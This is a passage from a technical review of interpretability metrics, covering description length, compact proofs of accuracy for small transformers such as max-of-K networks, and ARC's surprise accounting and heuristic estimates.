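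In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerated error and round the numbers as coarsely as it allows. Rounding to 1 bit would probably cause more error than any useful tolerance permits. This method is sensible, but the tolerance then determines the precision. Bushnaq and colleagues derive a similar rule for weights, in which the necessary precision rises as the tolerated error falls, and pieces that the network uses more often need more bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that a continuous parameter needs some scheme for rounding or coding it before it has a length.

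Description length depends on the code even when everyone agrees on the precision. Suppose half the tokens in a text concern animals, and half of those concern birds. With separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", the code from the A and B example takes about 1.62 bits per token. A code that first records whether there is an animal, and records whether it is a bird only when there is one, conveys the same facts in an average of 1.5 bits per token.

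For weights, α has a similar effect. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same kind of formula to decide when to merge pieces into larger components. With 10,000 components, two equally common rank-one pieces that appear together half the time should merge only if α is below about 6.6. Braun and colleagues say that α controls the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, all the components merge into one that contains the entire network, so the result is no different from the printout.

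### The tolerated error

The GPT-2 autoencoder's reconstruction captures 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods in the table are exact apart from rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, and a rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. Suppose the friend needs the activations at the full 7-bit precision, so you also have to send a correction for each of the 768 numbers. If the missing 7% of the variance is spread evenly, the errors are about a quarter the size of the activations, and each correction takes about 1.9 fewer bits than the number it corrects.

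The corrections then take about 3,903 bits, which brings the total to about 5,307, only 1% less than sending the activations directly. On this estimate, nearly all of the saving comes from not sending the friend the last 7%. The message is the same length whether the omitted part is noise or contains something important.

Fel and colleagues note that their training objective does not specify how accurate a reconstruction has to be. A safety reviewer who objected to an arbitrary 95% pass mark would object to an arbitrary tolerance for reconstruction error for the same reason.

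### The shortest explanation may not be good enough

Even if everyone agreed on the code, the precision and the tolerated error, the shortest explanation would only be the best of those researchers had tried. A 1,405-bit explanation is shorter than a 2,006-bit one, but a 700-bit one might still exist. Knowing the true minimum wouldn't help much either, because every network has a shortest description, even one with random weights. For that network, the shortest description is usually about as long as a list of the weights. To judge whether an explanation is good enough, a reviewer needs something else to compare its length with. One candidate is the bits of optimization, ARC's measure of how strongly training selected the model.

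Adding description length can also favor explanations that omit rare mechanisms. When the dictionary counts toward the length, an entry for something that happens on one token in a million adds about 5,400 bits in the GPT-2 example, as much as any other entry. Dropping that entry barely changes the average error, so the explanation can get shorter and stay within its error tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a piece that was essential on one token in two million and unimportant everywhere else would not count.

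## What does the length of a proof show about how well a network is understood?

Loss recovered and description length both depend on average error, but a formal proof about a network has to cover every input, so its writer can't ignore rare mechanisms. The length of the proof also gives another way to penalize an explanation for its size. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that someone who understands a network should be able to write a short proof of a strong guarantee about it. Their results on small networks support this, but the guarantees weaken quickly as the proofs get shorter, and nobody has yet proved a useful guarantee for a whole language model this way.

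### A program that computes a guarantee

A typical guarantee is "this network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly". Its proof has two parts. The first is a program, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number can never exceed the true accuracy:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every network M of the given design.

After proving Q once, a researcher can run C on any network of that design to get a valid lower bound on its accuracy. The full proof is Q plus a record of every step in C's run. The record is far longer than Q, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of computation C takes. They count the arithmetic operations and work out how the count grows with the size of the network and its inputs. They measure tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy.

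Two proofs need no understanding of the network. A program that always returns 0 immediately gives a valid but useless lower bound on accuracy. A program that runs the network on every possible input returns the exact accuracy, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. A researcher can also stop this brute-force check early and count the untested inputs as wrong, so checking 70% of the inputs takes 70% of the computation and proves at most 70% accuracy. The slides for the paper's conference talk, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), use this straight-line relation between computation and proven accuracy as the baseline that an explanation has to beat. This baseline is less arbitrary than the damaged networks used in loss recovered, because anyone could prove these bounds without knowing how the network works.

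Proof length still depends partly on convention, because the same argument can be longer in one system of logic than in another. Gross and colleagues accept any system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length. They also assume exact arithmetic and leave the rounding that computers do to future work.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

A proof works like an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of a network with the values that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", meaning worst-case ablation. If the network still answers correctly with those values, it will answer correctly whatever the unexplained parts do.

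A proof doesn't require choosing an ablation, a choice that makes loss recovered hard to interpret. The prover has to allow for the largest possible difference between the explanation and the real network, so an explanation that describes the wrong mechanism leads to a weak guarantee.

Trying every bad value on every input is infeasible, so the prover sorts the inputs into groups. For each group, C computes a simplified case that is at least as hard as any input in the group. If the network passes the simplified case, C certifies every input in the group. If it fails, C counts them all as wrong, even if the network gets most of them right. Knowing how the network works helps the prover choose groups of similar inputs, which shortens the proof without counting many correct answers as wrong.

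### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a very simple task. The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, and the brute-force proof was feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers. They trained 151 networks with different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. Average accuracy over all the sequences was 99.92%.

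The networks are transformers, the design behind current language models, but with only one layer and one attention head. The head scores each of the four numbers, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the information from the four positions. This average, plus a small direct contribution from the last number in the sequence, produces 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

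Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 37, 9, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37.

Two other findings matter for the proofs. First, the attention scores hardly depend on the last number, even though the head computes them from it. In a table of the scores with a row for each possible last number, the rows are almost identical, so the table is very nearly rank one. Its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next. Second, the order of the numbers hardly matters. Deleting the effect of position on attention changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

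The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

### Three proofs of different lengths

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It takes about 2^47 operations and certifies the exact accuracy.

The second proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position, here 64. It splits the network's computation into five tables, which cover the effects of the numbers and their positions on attention, their effects on the output, and the direct contribution of the last number. Consider the sequence 7, 40, 22, 15. The proof checks sequences made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, such as 40, 15 and 7, or 40, 15 and 22. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the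 original sequence, because attention takes a weighted average, and mixing the 7 and the 22 can't be worse than the worse of the two. The proof also assumes the least favourable order, so it doesn't have to check each order separately.

This leaves at most 64 × 64 × 64 combinations of numbers, or about 262,000, and the tables make each one quick to check. The cubic proof takes about 2^25 operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force, and certifies 95.3% accuracy on average.

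A sub-cubic proof uses too few operations to examine every combination of three numbers. Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the proof treats them all as if they were the most harmful one. It also counts a sequence as wrong if it contains a number too close to the maximum. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this applied to about 6.9% of the sequences. The proof also takes the worst case of some contributions separately, instead of checking which ones can occur together. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. The best sub-cubic proof in the comparison below takes about 2^21 operations and certifies 70.2%.

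| Proof | Operations | Average certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Best sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with a low-rank attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest bound on attention errors | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

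All of these proofs do far better than a brute-force check that is stopped early. On these figures, 2^25 operations would run the network on about four sequences, whereas the cubic proof certifies about 16 million.

The tightest of the short proofs uses the least understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs contain little about what the network is doing until they try to avoid computing the full attention table. The cubic proof relies on the separation into five tables, but not on the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. So it is possible to prove a guarantee of 95% while knowing rather little about the mechanism. The guarantee is better evidence of understanding when the proof is too short to have worked without that understanding.

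The length of a proof measures only the computation needed to check it, so a short proof can still take a great deal of computation to find. For example, the sub-cubic proof uses a table of minimum gaps to decide which numbers are too close to the maximum. The simplest way to find those gaps takes longer than brute force, but once somebody has found them, the proof only has to store and verify them.

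The advantage over brute force grows quickly with sequence length. Gross and colleagues reused their strategies on 604 more networks, including some that find the largest of 20 numbers. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, or about 2^70 times the computing used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified 88.4% on average, compared with 94.1% for 5 numbers and 91.4% for 10.

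### Counting what is still unexplained

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's structural assumptions are correct. The brute-force proof makes no structural assumptions, so each of the 2^24 sequences could have any 64 output scores, which gives 2^30 free parameters. For the cubic proof, the free parameters are the 12,800 entries of the five tables, which rounds to 2^14.

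Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive. Much of the range comes from the gap between brute force and the other proofs in the table, which differ from one another by a factor of 4 at most.

The count is better understood as the amount of behaviour that somebody still has to check case by case. It doesn't compare an explanation with a printout of the network, since the whole network has 8,320 weights and the cubic proof leaves more free numbers than that.

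Among proofs of similar length, a better explanation should give a tighter bound. The table seems to show the opposite, because the proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data. Shorter proofs compress the network more, and compression nearly always discards something.

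They tested this with strategies that replace the attention table with its rank-one approximation. The approximation is more faithful in some of the 151 networks than in others, which they measured by the ratio of the table's first component to its second. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the best-fitting line was

tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio,

with an R² of 0.41, so differences in the ratio account for about 41% of the variation in tightness. The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, and one standard deviation more adds only about 2.6 percentage points to the bound. For other sequence lengths and number ranges, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42. More faithful explanations do seem to give tighter guarantees at the same length, but most of the variation comes from something else.

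Some of the looseness in a bound can come from the prover's technique. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms, and a larger last number raises one and lowers the other. Taking the worst case of each term separately assumes that the last number is large and small at once. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the last number's average effect from one term to the other before taking the worst cases. In the table, this averaging step raises the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the rounded proof length or unexplained dimensionality. Choosing where to use it takes some knowledge of which terms vary, but a low bound can also result from a crude proof based on a good explanation.

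### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the slower steps in a sub-cubic proof. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this step by splitting each matrix into its strongest components, which they could multiply quickly, and a small remainder. The proof must then limit the error that the four remainders produce together. In the network they studied most closely, the entries of the remainders look like random noise.

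The four remainders can stretch an input by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product could therefore stretch an input by a factor of about 30 if each matrix's largest output pointed in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. The directions don't line up, and the true maximum is about 7.6. Proving this without multiplying the matrices would require some fact about how they fit together, and noise has no obvious pattern that would provide one. The prover therefore has to assume that the small unexplained remainders combine in the worst way, a problem called compounding structureless error.

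The effect on the attention scores depends on how the prover limits the error. The figures below give the largest difference the error can make between two scores in the same row. Before the network's final rescaling of the scores, which is the scale used here, an increase of 1 in a number corresponds to a score difference of about 7.

| How the prover limits the error | Largest possible difference |
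|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them | 5.7 |
| Limit each one separately, by differences within rows | 97 |
| Limit each one separately, by overall size | 2,732 |

The true error of 1.85 is too small to make the head attend more to a smaller number than to the maximum. With a limit of 97 on the error, the prover can guarantee that the maximum gets more attention than another number only if the two are at least about 14 apart. With a limit of 2,732, they would have to be about 390 apart, which is impossible because the numbers only go up to 63. When Gross and colleagues reduced each matrix to rank one and assumed the worst about the rest, the bound on accuracy was trivial. The last proof in the earlier table uses a more careful version of this method, but still certifies less than half as much as the best sub-cubic proof.

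They also replaced the remainders with random numbers drawn from the same distribution. The largest difference then averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The network's true error is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders have some structure. A researcher who assumed they were random would have underestimated the error by nearly 30%. Gross and colleagues suggest that training allows larger errors for larger numbers, since a large maximum is usually further from the second-largest number.

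All of this concerns a single attention head. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, and ARC has produced such a heuristic estimate for the same max-of-K model. The conference slides also list sampling and training the network further as possible remedies.

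### Proofs as a referee between explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They are the third team in the dispute over networks that compose shuffles. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Each of the 14,400 inputs is a pair of shuffles, and the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

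In their explanation, the neurons' weights come from a small set of points that the shuffles rearrange, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. If a network is built exactly this way, its score for a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. Because of this symmetry, a single run can check all 14,400 pairs.

Their program builds this idealised network from the explanation and the real network's weights. It computes the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. It certifies a pair if the margin is larger than this maximum difference. The bound is valid even if the explanation is false, because a false explanation only makes the maximum difference larger or the margin smaller.

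The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and the average certified accuracy was 50.4%. This average is misleading because the proof certified nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. A proof based on the second team's explanation certified 0% for every network. That explanation correctly describes patterns in individual neurons, but it leaves so much open about how they combine that it can't rule out the network getting every answer wrong.

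When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't fit their explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been constant across a circuit varied. Others lacked some of the required neurons. The average bound was 91.7% in the 55 networks with neither defect. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove guarantees.

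Ablation-style tests had not exposed the problem. The second team had intervened on the networks' internals and reported results consistent with its explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results were still consistent with it.

They caution, though, that while a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a useless bound is only weak evidence against it. Turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and they may have made assumptions about the second team's explanation that were more pessimistic than necessary. A reviewer could therefore use a tight proof to accept an explanation, but couldn't safely reject one just because nobody had found such a proof.

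### Compressing a layer of neurons

The max-of-K networks have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a standard transformer that passes each position's activations through a layer of neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP in small transformers trained to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. Earlier researchers had worked out which waves go into the MLP and which come out, but they had to run it on every input to check what happened in between.

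Yip and colleagues found that the neurons perform numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. A simple formula gives the exact area, which is largest for the correct answer, so the formula can replace 512 neurons as long as the rectangles' error is small.

To bound this error, they used the fact that the curve's slope is always between −2 and 2. Within a rectangle, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the horizontal distance from the point where the two meet. Adding up these bounds takes one step per neuron, and the total holds for every pair of inputs at once.

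In Yip and colleagues' main network, the true error was between 3% and 5% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency of the wave. The proved limits were between 48% and 70%. The limits are loose because the method treats every rectangle's error as harmful, but some rectangles are too high and others are too low, so much of the error cancels. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation with little computation. The attention head had the same kind of problem, although here the errors come from a pattern that they largely understand.

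They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of these, the measured errors were all below 10%, and the median proved limit was 40%.

These figures cover only one part of the MLP's calculation, using each neuron's main frequency, so they don't guarantee accuracy. The network's final scores fit a different formula better than the one this calculation produces on its own, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker secondary frequencies, which help when the main calculation barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

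### Attempts on language models

In all three studies, people wrote a new proof strategy by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to scaling to larger networks. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses one dictionary to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The paper proposes automating the work by developing a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so that training a crosscoder on a new network would also supply a proof about it.

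The recipe follows the reconstruction error through the network. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error from the layer.

If K is 3 in each of four layers, an error at the start would be multiplied by 81 by the end. New errors arise partly because several dictionary entries affect the same neuron, and their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects.

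The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were useless for the full model, but not within a single MLP layer. The paper also uses the error from interacting entries as a training penalty. This raised the strongest entry's share of the activity at each neuron from 30% to 60% while barely worsening reconstruction. In one layer, keeping only the strongest entry at each neuron retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. Crosscoders trained this way should be easier to write proofs about, but no one has shown that the improvement is enough for a whole model.

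Other researchers have obtained formal guarantees by covering only some inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves an upper bound on the difference between a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and a language model's real activations when words in a given sentence are replaced with synonyms. It does this one layer at a time because current verification programs can't handle the whole model. In GPT-2, the proved bound was fairly small in an early layer and grew in later ones. The errors on deliberately chosen inputs grew too, so the autoencoders were less faithful in later layers, and the looseness of the proof was not the only reason the bound grew.

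Retraining the autoencoder for one layer with the proof in mind cut the proved error by about 90%. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active dictionary entries for a sentence were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after the changes. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use similar verification programs to find circuits in vision models, with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs. Neither of these papers uses proof length to judge an explanation, so they extend the worst-case part of the approach but not its measurement of compression.

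### How short and how tight is enough?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. None of the papers on these proofs uses the two measures to derive a threshold for a good enough explanation. Gross and colleagues plot the best bound they found at each length but don't identify any point on the curve as sufficient. Wu and colleagues report how many networks reached 95% but don't argue that 95% is the right level.

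Yip and colleagues come closest, saying that an explanation has "some validity" if it limits the relative error to less than 1 in time proportional to the number of parameters. The condition on time is well justified, since a checker has to read every weight at least once and no general proof can be much shorter than that. The condition on error is much weaker. Their naive limit of 0.85 is already below 1, so an explanation can meet the condition without adding much.

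A stricter condition on tightness would need its own justification, and a figure that seems high may not be enough for a safety case. The cubic proof's 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncertified, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. A dangerous behaviour on one input in a million could easily occur among the uncertified sequences. Because the proof handles groups of inputs separately, a reviewer can see which groups have no guarantee and test them further.

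If the target for a proof's length is the time needed to read the weights, proofs about the max-of-K networks are still some way from meeting it with a useful guarantee. The most compressed proof that Gross and colleagues report takes roughly that long to handle the attention scores and the direct contribution of the last number, and it certifies 28.3% accuracy on average. It still multiplies out the matrices that copy the chosen number to the output, because the team couldn't find a faster way to bound the errors there.

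## How does surprise accounting put length and error in the same units?

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large neural networks. It looks instead for explanations that give a best guess about a network's behaviour, and scores them by surprise accounting, which measures both length and error in bits.

### Why it is hard to prove that structure is absent

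A proof about a network has to account even for interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. In some vision networks, for example, a curve-detecting neuron in an early layer feeds another in a later layer. Researchers who find this connection usually conclude that the later neuron gets its information from the earlier one. A proof would also have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal. There is probably no such neuron, but proving this would require checking everything else that feeds the later neuron.

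Mathematicians have the same difficulty. They strongly believe that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the decimals of π in the long run. In 2024, ARC listed this belief among the statements that people considered out of reach of proof, along with claims about certain cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to scramble data. Proving that no pattern exists is harder than proving that one does, because you have to rule out every possible pattern instead of finding one.

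### The presumption of independence

People still make good guesses about π. Nobody knows of a reason for any digit to be more common than another, so the natural guess is that each makes up a tenth of the decimals. There is also no known reason for a 7 to be more or less likely after a 0, so the natural guess is that "07" appears at 1/10 × 1/10 of positions, or one in a hundred.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give the rule behind the second guess. If you have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, then

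P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

They call this the presumption of independence. ARC calls an estimate built this way a heuristic explanation. It assumes only the structure that somebody has pointed out, and gives a best guess instead of a guarantee. ARC now more often calls the resulting number a mechanistic estimate.

Counting the zeros in the first million decimals of π would also give an answer close to a tenth, but this is a different kind of reasoning. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls it inductive, because it assumes that the digits nobody has looked at resemble the ones somebody has. A heuristic explanation is deductive. It starts from the definition of the thing and works forward, so it has some chance of showing why the answer is what it is. (This is Gabriel Wu, who worked at ARC as a visiting researcher, and not the Wu who led the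 study of group operations.)

### How new structure overturns an estimate

Near a large number N, roughly one whole number in ln N is prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive numbers up to N that are both prime, or about 5,200 for N = 1,000,000. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The same calculation also gives 5,200 for "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", but this estimate is much better, since all the corrections that mathematicians know of raise it by only about 30%.

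Until we consider even numbers, the two calculations look equally good, and both imply with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two sources of uncertainty. A heuristic estimate can allow for chance, such as a stretch of numbers that happens to contain few primes, but not for structure that nobody has noticed yet, so its stated confidence may be far too high.

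Wu gives another example, the number of completed Sudoku grids. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit once. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are all correct, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

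One more fact closes most of the gap. If all the boxes are correct, and two of the three rows that run through the same boxes are correct, the third row must be correct too. The same goes for columns, so 6 of the 18 remaining conditions are redundant. Dropping them raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is still too low by a factor of more than 200. No one could have told from the estimate of 15,000 that such a simple fact was missing.

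True facts can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and you have no information about them, so your estimate of their sum is 0. Somebody proves that A is +1, and you raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so your estimate was off by 1 and is now off by 2. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. This is a serious problem for a safety case, because the developer chooses which facts about the network to present.

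ARC hopes people can reach a reliable conclusion by searching thoroughly for structure, without having to prove they have found all of it.

### An estimate for the max-of-K network

ARC tested the idea on the networks that find the largest number in a sequence. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) studied one that takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64. The aim was to estimate the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.

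The method follows whole distributions through the network instead of individual sequences. For each possible largest number, it works out how the attention scores are distributed and summarises each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution from lowest to highest. It then combines these summaries as if they were independent. For example, it treats the scores of the nine smaller numbers as nine independent draws from one distribution. The calculation took about three seconds.

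The estimate was 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%. For sequences of ten numbers, the cubic proofs by Gross and colleagues certified 91.4% accuracy on average. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wu studied a single network, excluded repeated numbers and measured probability instead of accuracy. The estimate is much closer to the truth than the bound, but a nearly perfect network is an easy test, because anyone who assumed that it worked would have guessed a number close to 100%.

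Wu therefore added random noise to the network's weights to make 100 worse networks. The estimates still tracked the true figures, but they were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten values per distribution gave consistently lower estimates, so the result also depends on a setting the analyst picks. A proved lower bound never exceeds the true figure, which matters because a safety reviewer would probably mind an overestimate more than an underestimate.

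An accurate estimate doesn't show much understanding if it rests on a very long list of separate observations about the network. Wu had not added up the surprise of this explanation but strongly suspected it was too high by ARC's standard.

### The formula

Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's introduction to surprise accounting in June 2024, defines the score as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

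The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it "just worked out" for no apparent reason. If an explanation depends on a weight being positive, and the weight could as easily have been negative, that adds 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the explanation gives to the behaviour. Hilton compares the two parts to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, respectively.

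### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND or OR gates, with NOTs on some of the connections, and a final gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

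Without an explanation, each output is a coin toss. Getting TRUE every time is then a surprise of 256 bits.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so stating this takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of about 0.415 bits. The surprise over 256 inputs is 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the observation gives a total of 107.25 bits.

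The NOTs also follow a pattern. Every connection into a gate in the top half is paired with one in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT, and in every later layer, either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the pair of connections into the final gate. Each pair could have either matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits of surprise.

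Because of this pattern, the two halves start out with opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one of two corresponding gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposite. If both gates are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. The explanation does not yet include the gate types, so it assumes that the two cases are equally likely, and the correlation halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. This makes the two inputs of the final OR slightly less likely to both be FALSE, and the probability that it outputs TRUE rises to 0.78125. The explanation now takes 16 bits and leaves 91.17 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.17.

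Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. Together with the pattern of NOTs, this makes the bottom half always output the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and nothing is left to explain.

| What the explanation has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Probability of TRUE | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
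|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The 23 bits mean that if you built circuits of this shape by tossing a coin for every gate and every NOT, about one in 2²³, or 8.4 million, would have all these patterns.

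Describing the pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits and saves just over 15, so on its own it barely reduces the total surprise. Describing only the pattern of ANDs and ORs adds 7 bits and saves nothing, which raises the total to 114.25. Nearly all of the benefit comes from having both patterns. ARC hopes eventually to find explanations automatically by adjusting them step by step to reduce total surprise. A search that kept only changes that helped immediately could miss an explanation like this one.

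A printout of the circuit would take 45 bits, 15 for the gates and 30 for whether each connection has a NOT. But it wouldn't show that the output is always TRUE. Somebody would still have to run the circuit on all 256 inputs. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a calculation with an unexpected result adds to the surprise of the explanation, so the score doesn't reward a printout the way loss recovered does.

Surprise accounting allows for behaviour that has no short explanation. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table may have the lowest total surprise of any explanation, and ARC would then accept it as good enough. Similarly, the best explanation of a hash function's output may be to treat it as random.

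### Is 23 the lowest possible total?

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, making a negated copy for the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR. Hilton concludes that there is no further structure to exploit, barring a fluke. That seems right, but leaving structure out of an explanation can also lower its total surprise.

Hilton's construction made the circuit more regular than it needed to be, because the output would still always be TRUE if some of the paired gates were of the same type. Only one of the four possible combinations of gates in a pair breaks the argument. In a circuit with no NOTs after the first layer, for instance, that combination is AND with AND. An explanation that only rules out the bad combination in every pair takes log2(4/3) bits per pair, or 2.9 bits for all seven, instead of 7. With the 16 bits for the final OR and the NOTs, the total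 is 18.9 bits.

So the total depends on how precisely the explanation states each fact, and a fair score requires searching for the weakest statement that still gives the explanation what it needs. If that statement is easy to overlook in a circuit with 15 gates, it will be in a network with millions of weights too.

### Two older relatives

ARC notes that total surprise closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing statistical models of the same data. For a model with k adjustable parameters and n data points, the BIC is proportional to

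(k/2) × log2(n) + surprise of the data under the fitted model,

with both terms in bits. Take the string of 10,000 digits in which four-fifths are 0s. A fair coin has no adjustable parameters and gives a score of 10,000. A biased coin has one, which costs about 6.6 bits, and leaves about 7,219 bits of surprise in the data. The biased coin wins easily. In the BIC, the price of a parameter depends on the amount of data. In surprise accounting, the price of an observation depends on how likely it was to be true by chance.

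The formula looks even more like the two-part code of minimum description length. Hilton agrees that the basic idea is the same but says the two methods solve different problems. Minimum description length is a way to choose a model for a set of data. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, the method would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit summarizes the outputs perfectly, but a heuristic explanation has to show why Hilton's particular arrangement of gates produces them, so it can't replace his circuit with a simpler one that behaves the same way.

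### Which inputs count

The surprise given the explanation is a sum over inputs, so rare exceptions aren't diluted as they are in an average. Suppose a circuit with a million possible inputs outputs FALSE for exactly one of them. An explanation that attributes the exception to chance can give TRUE a probability of 0.999999 for each input. The 999,999 TRUEs then add about 1.4 bits of surprise, and the single FALSE adds 19.9. Explaining the exception would lower the total if it took fewer than about 21 bits. A mechanism inside a real network could easily take more than that to explain, so the explanation with the lowest total can leave out a rare mechanism, just as the shortest description can.

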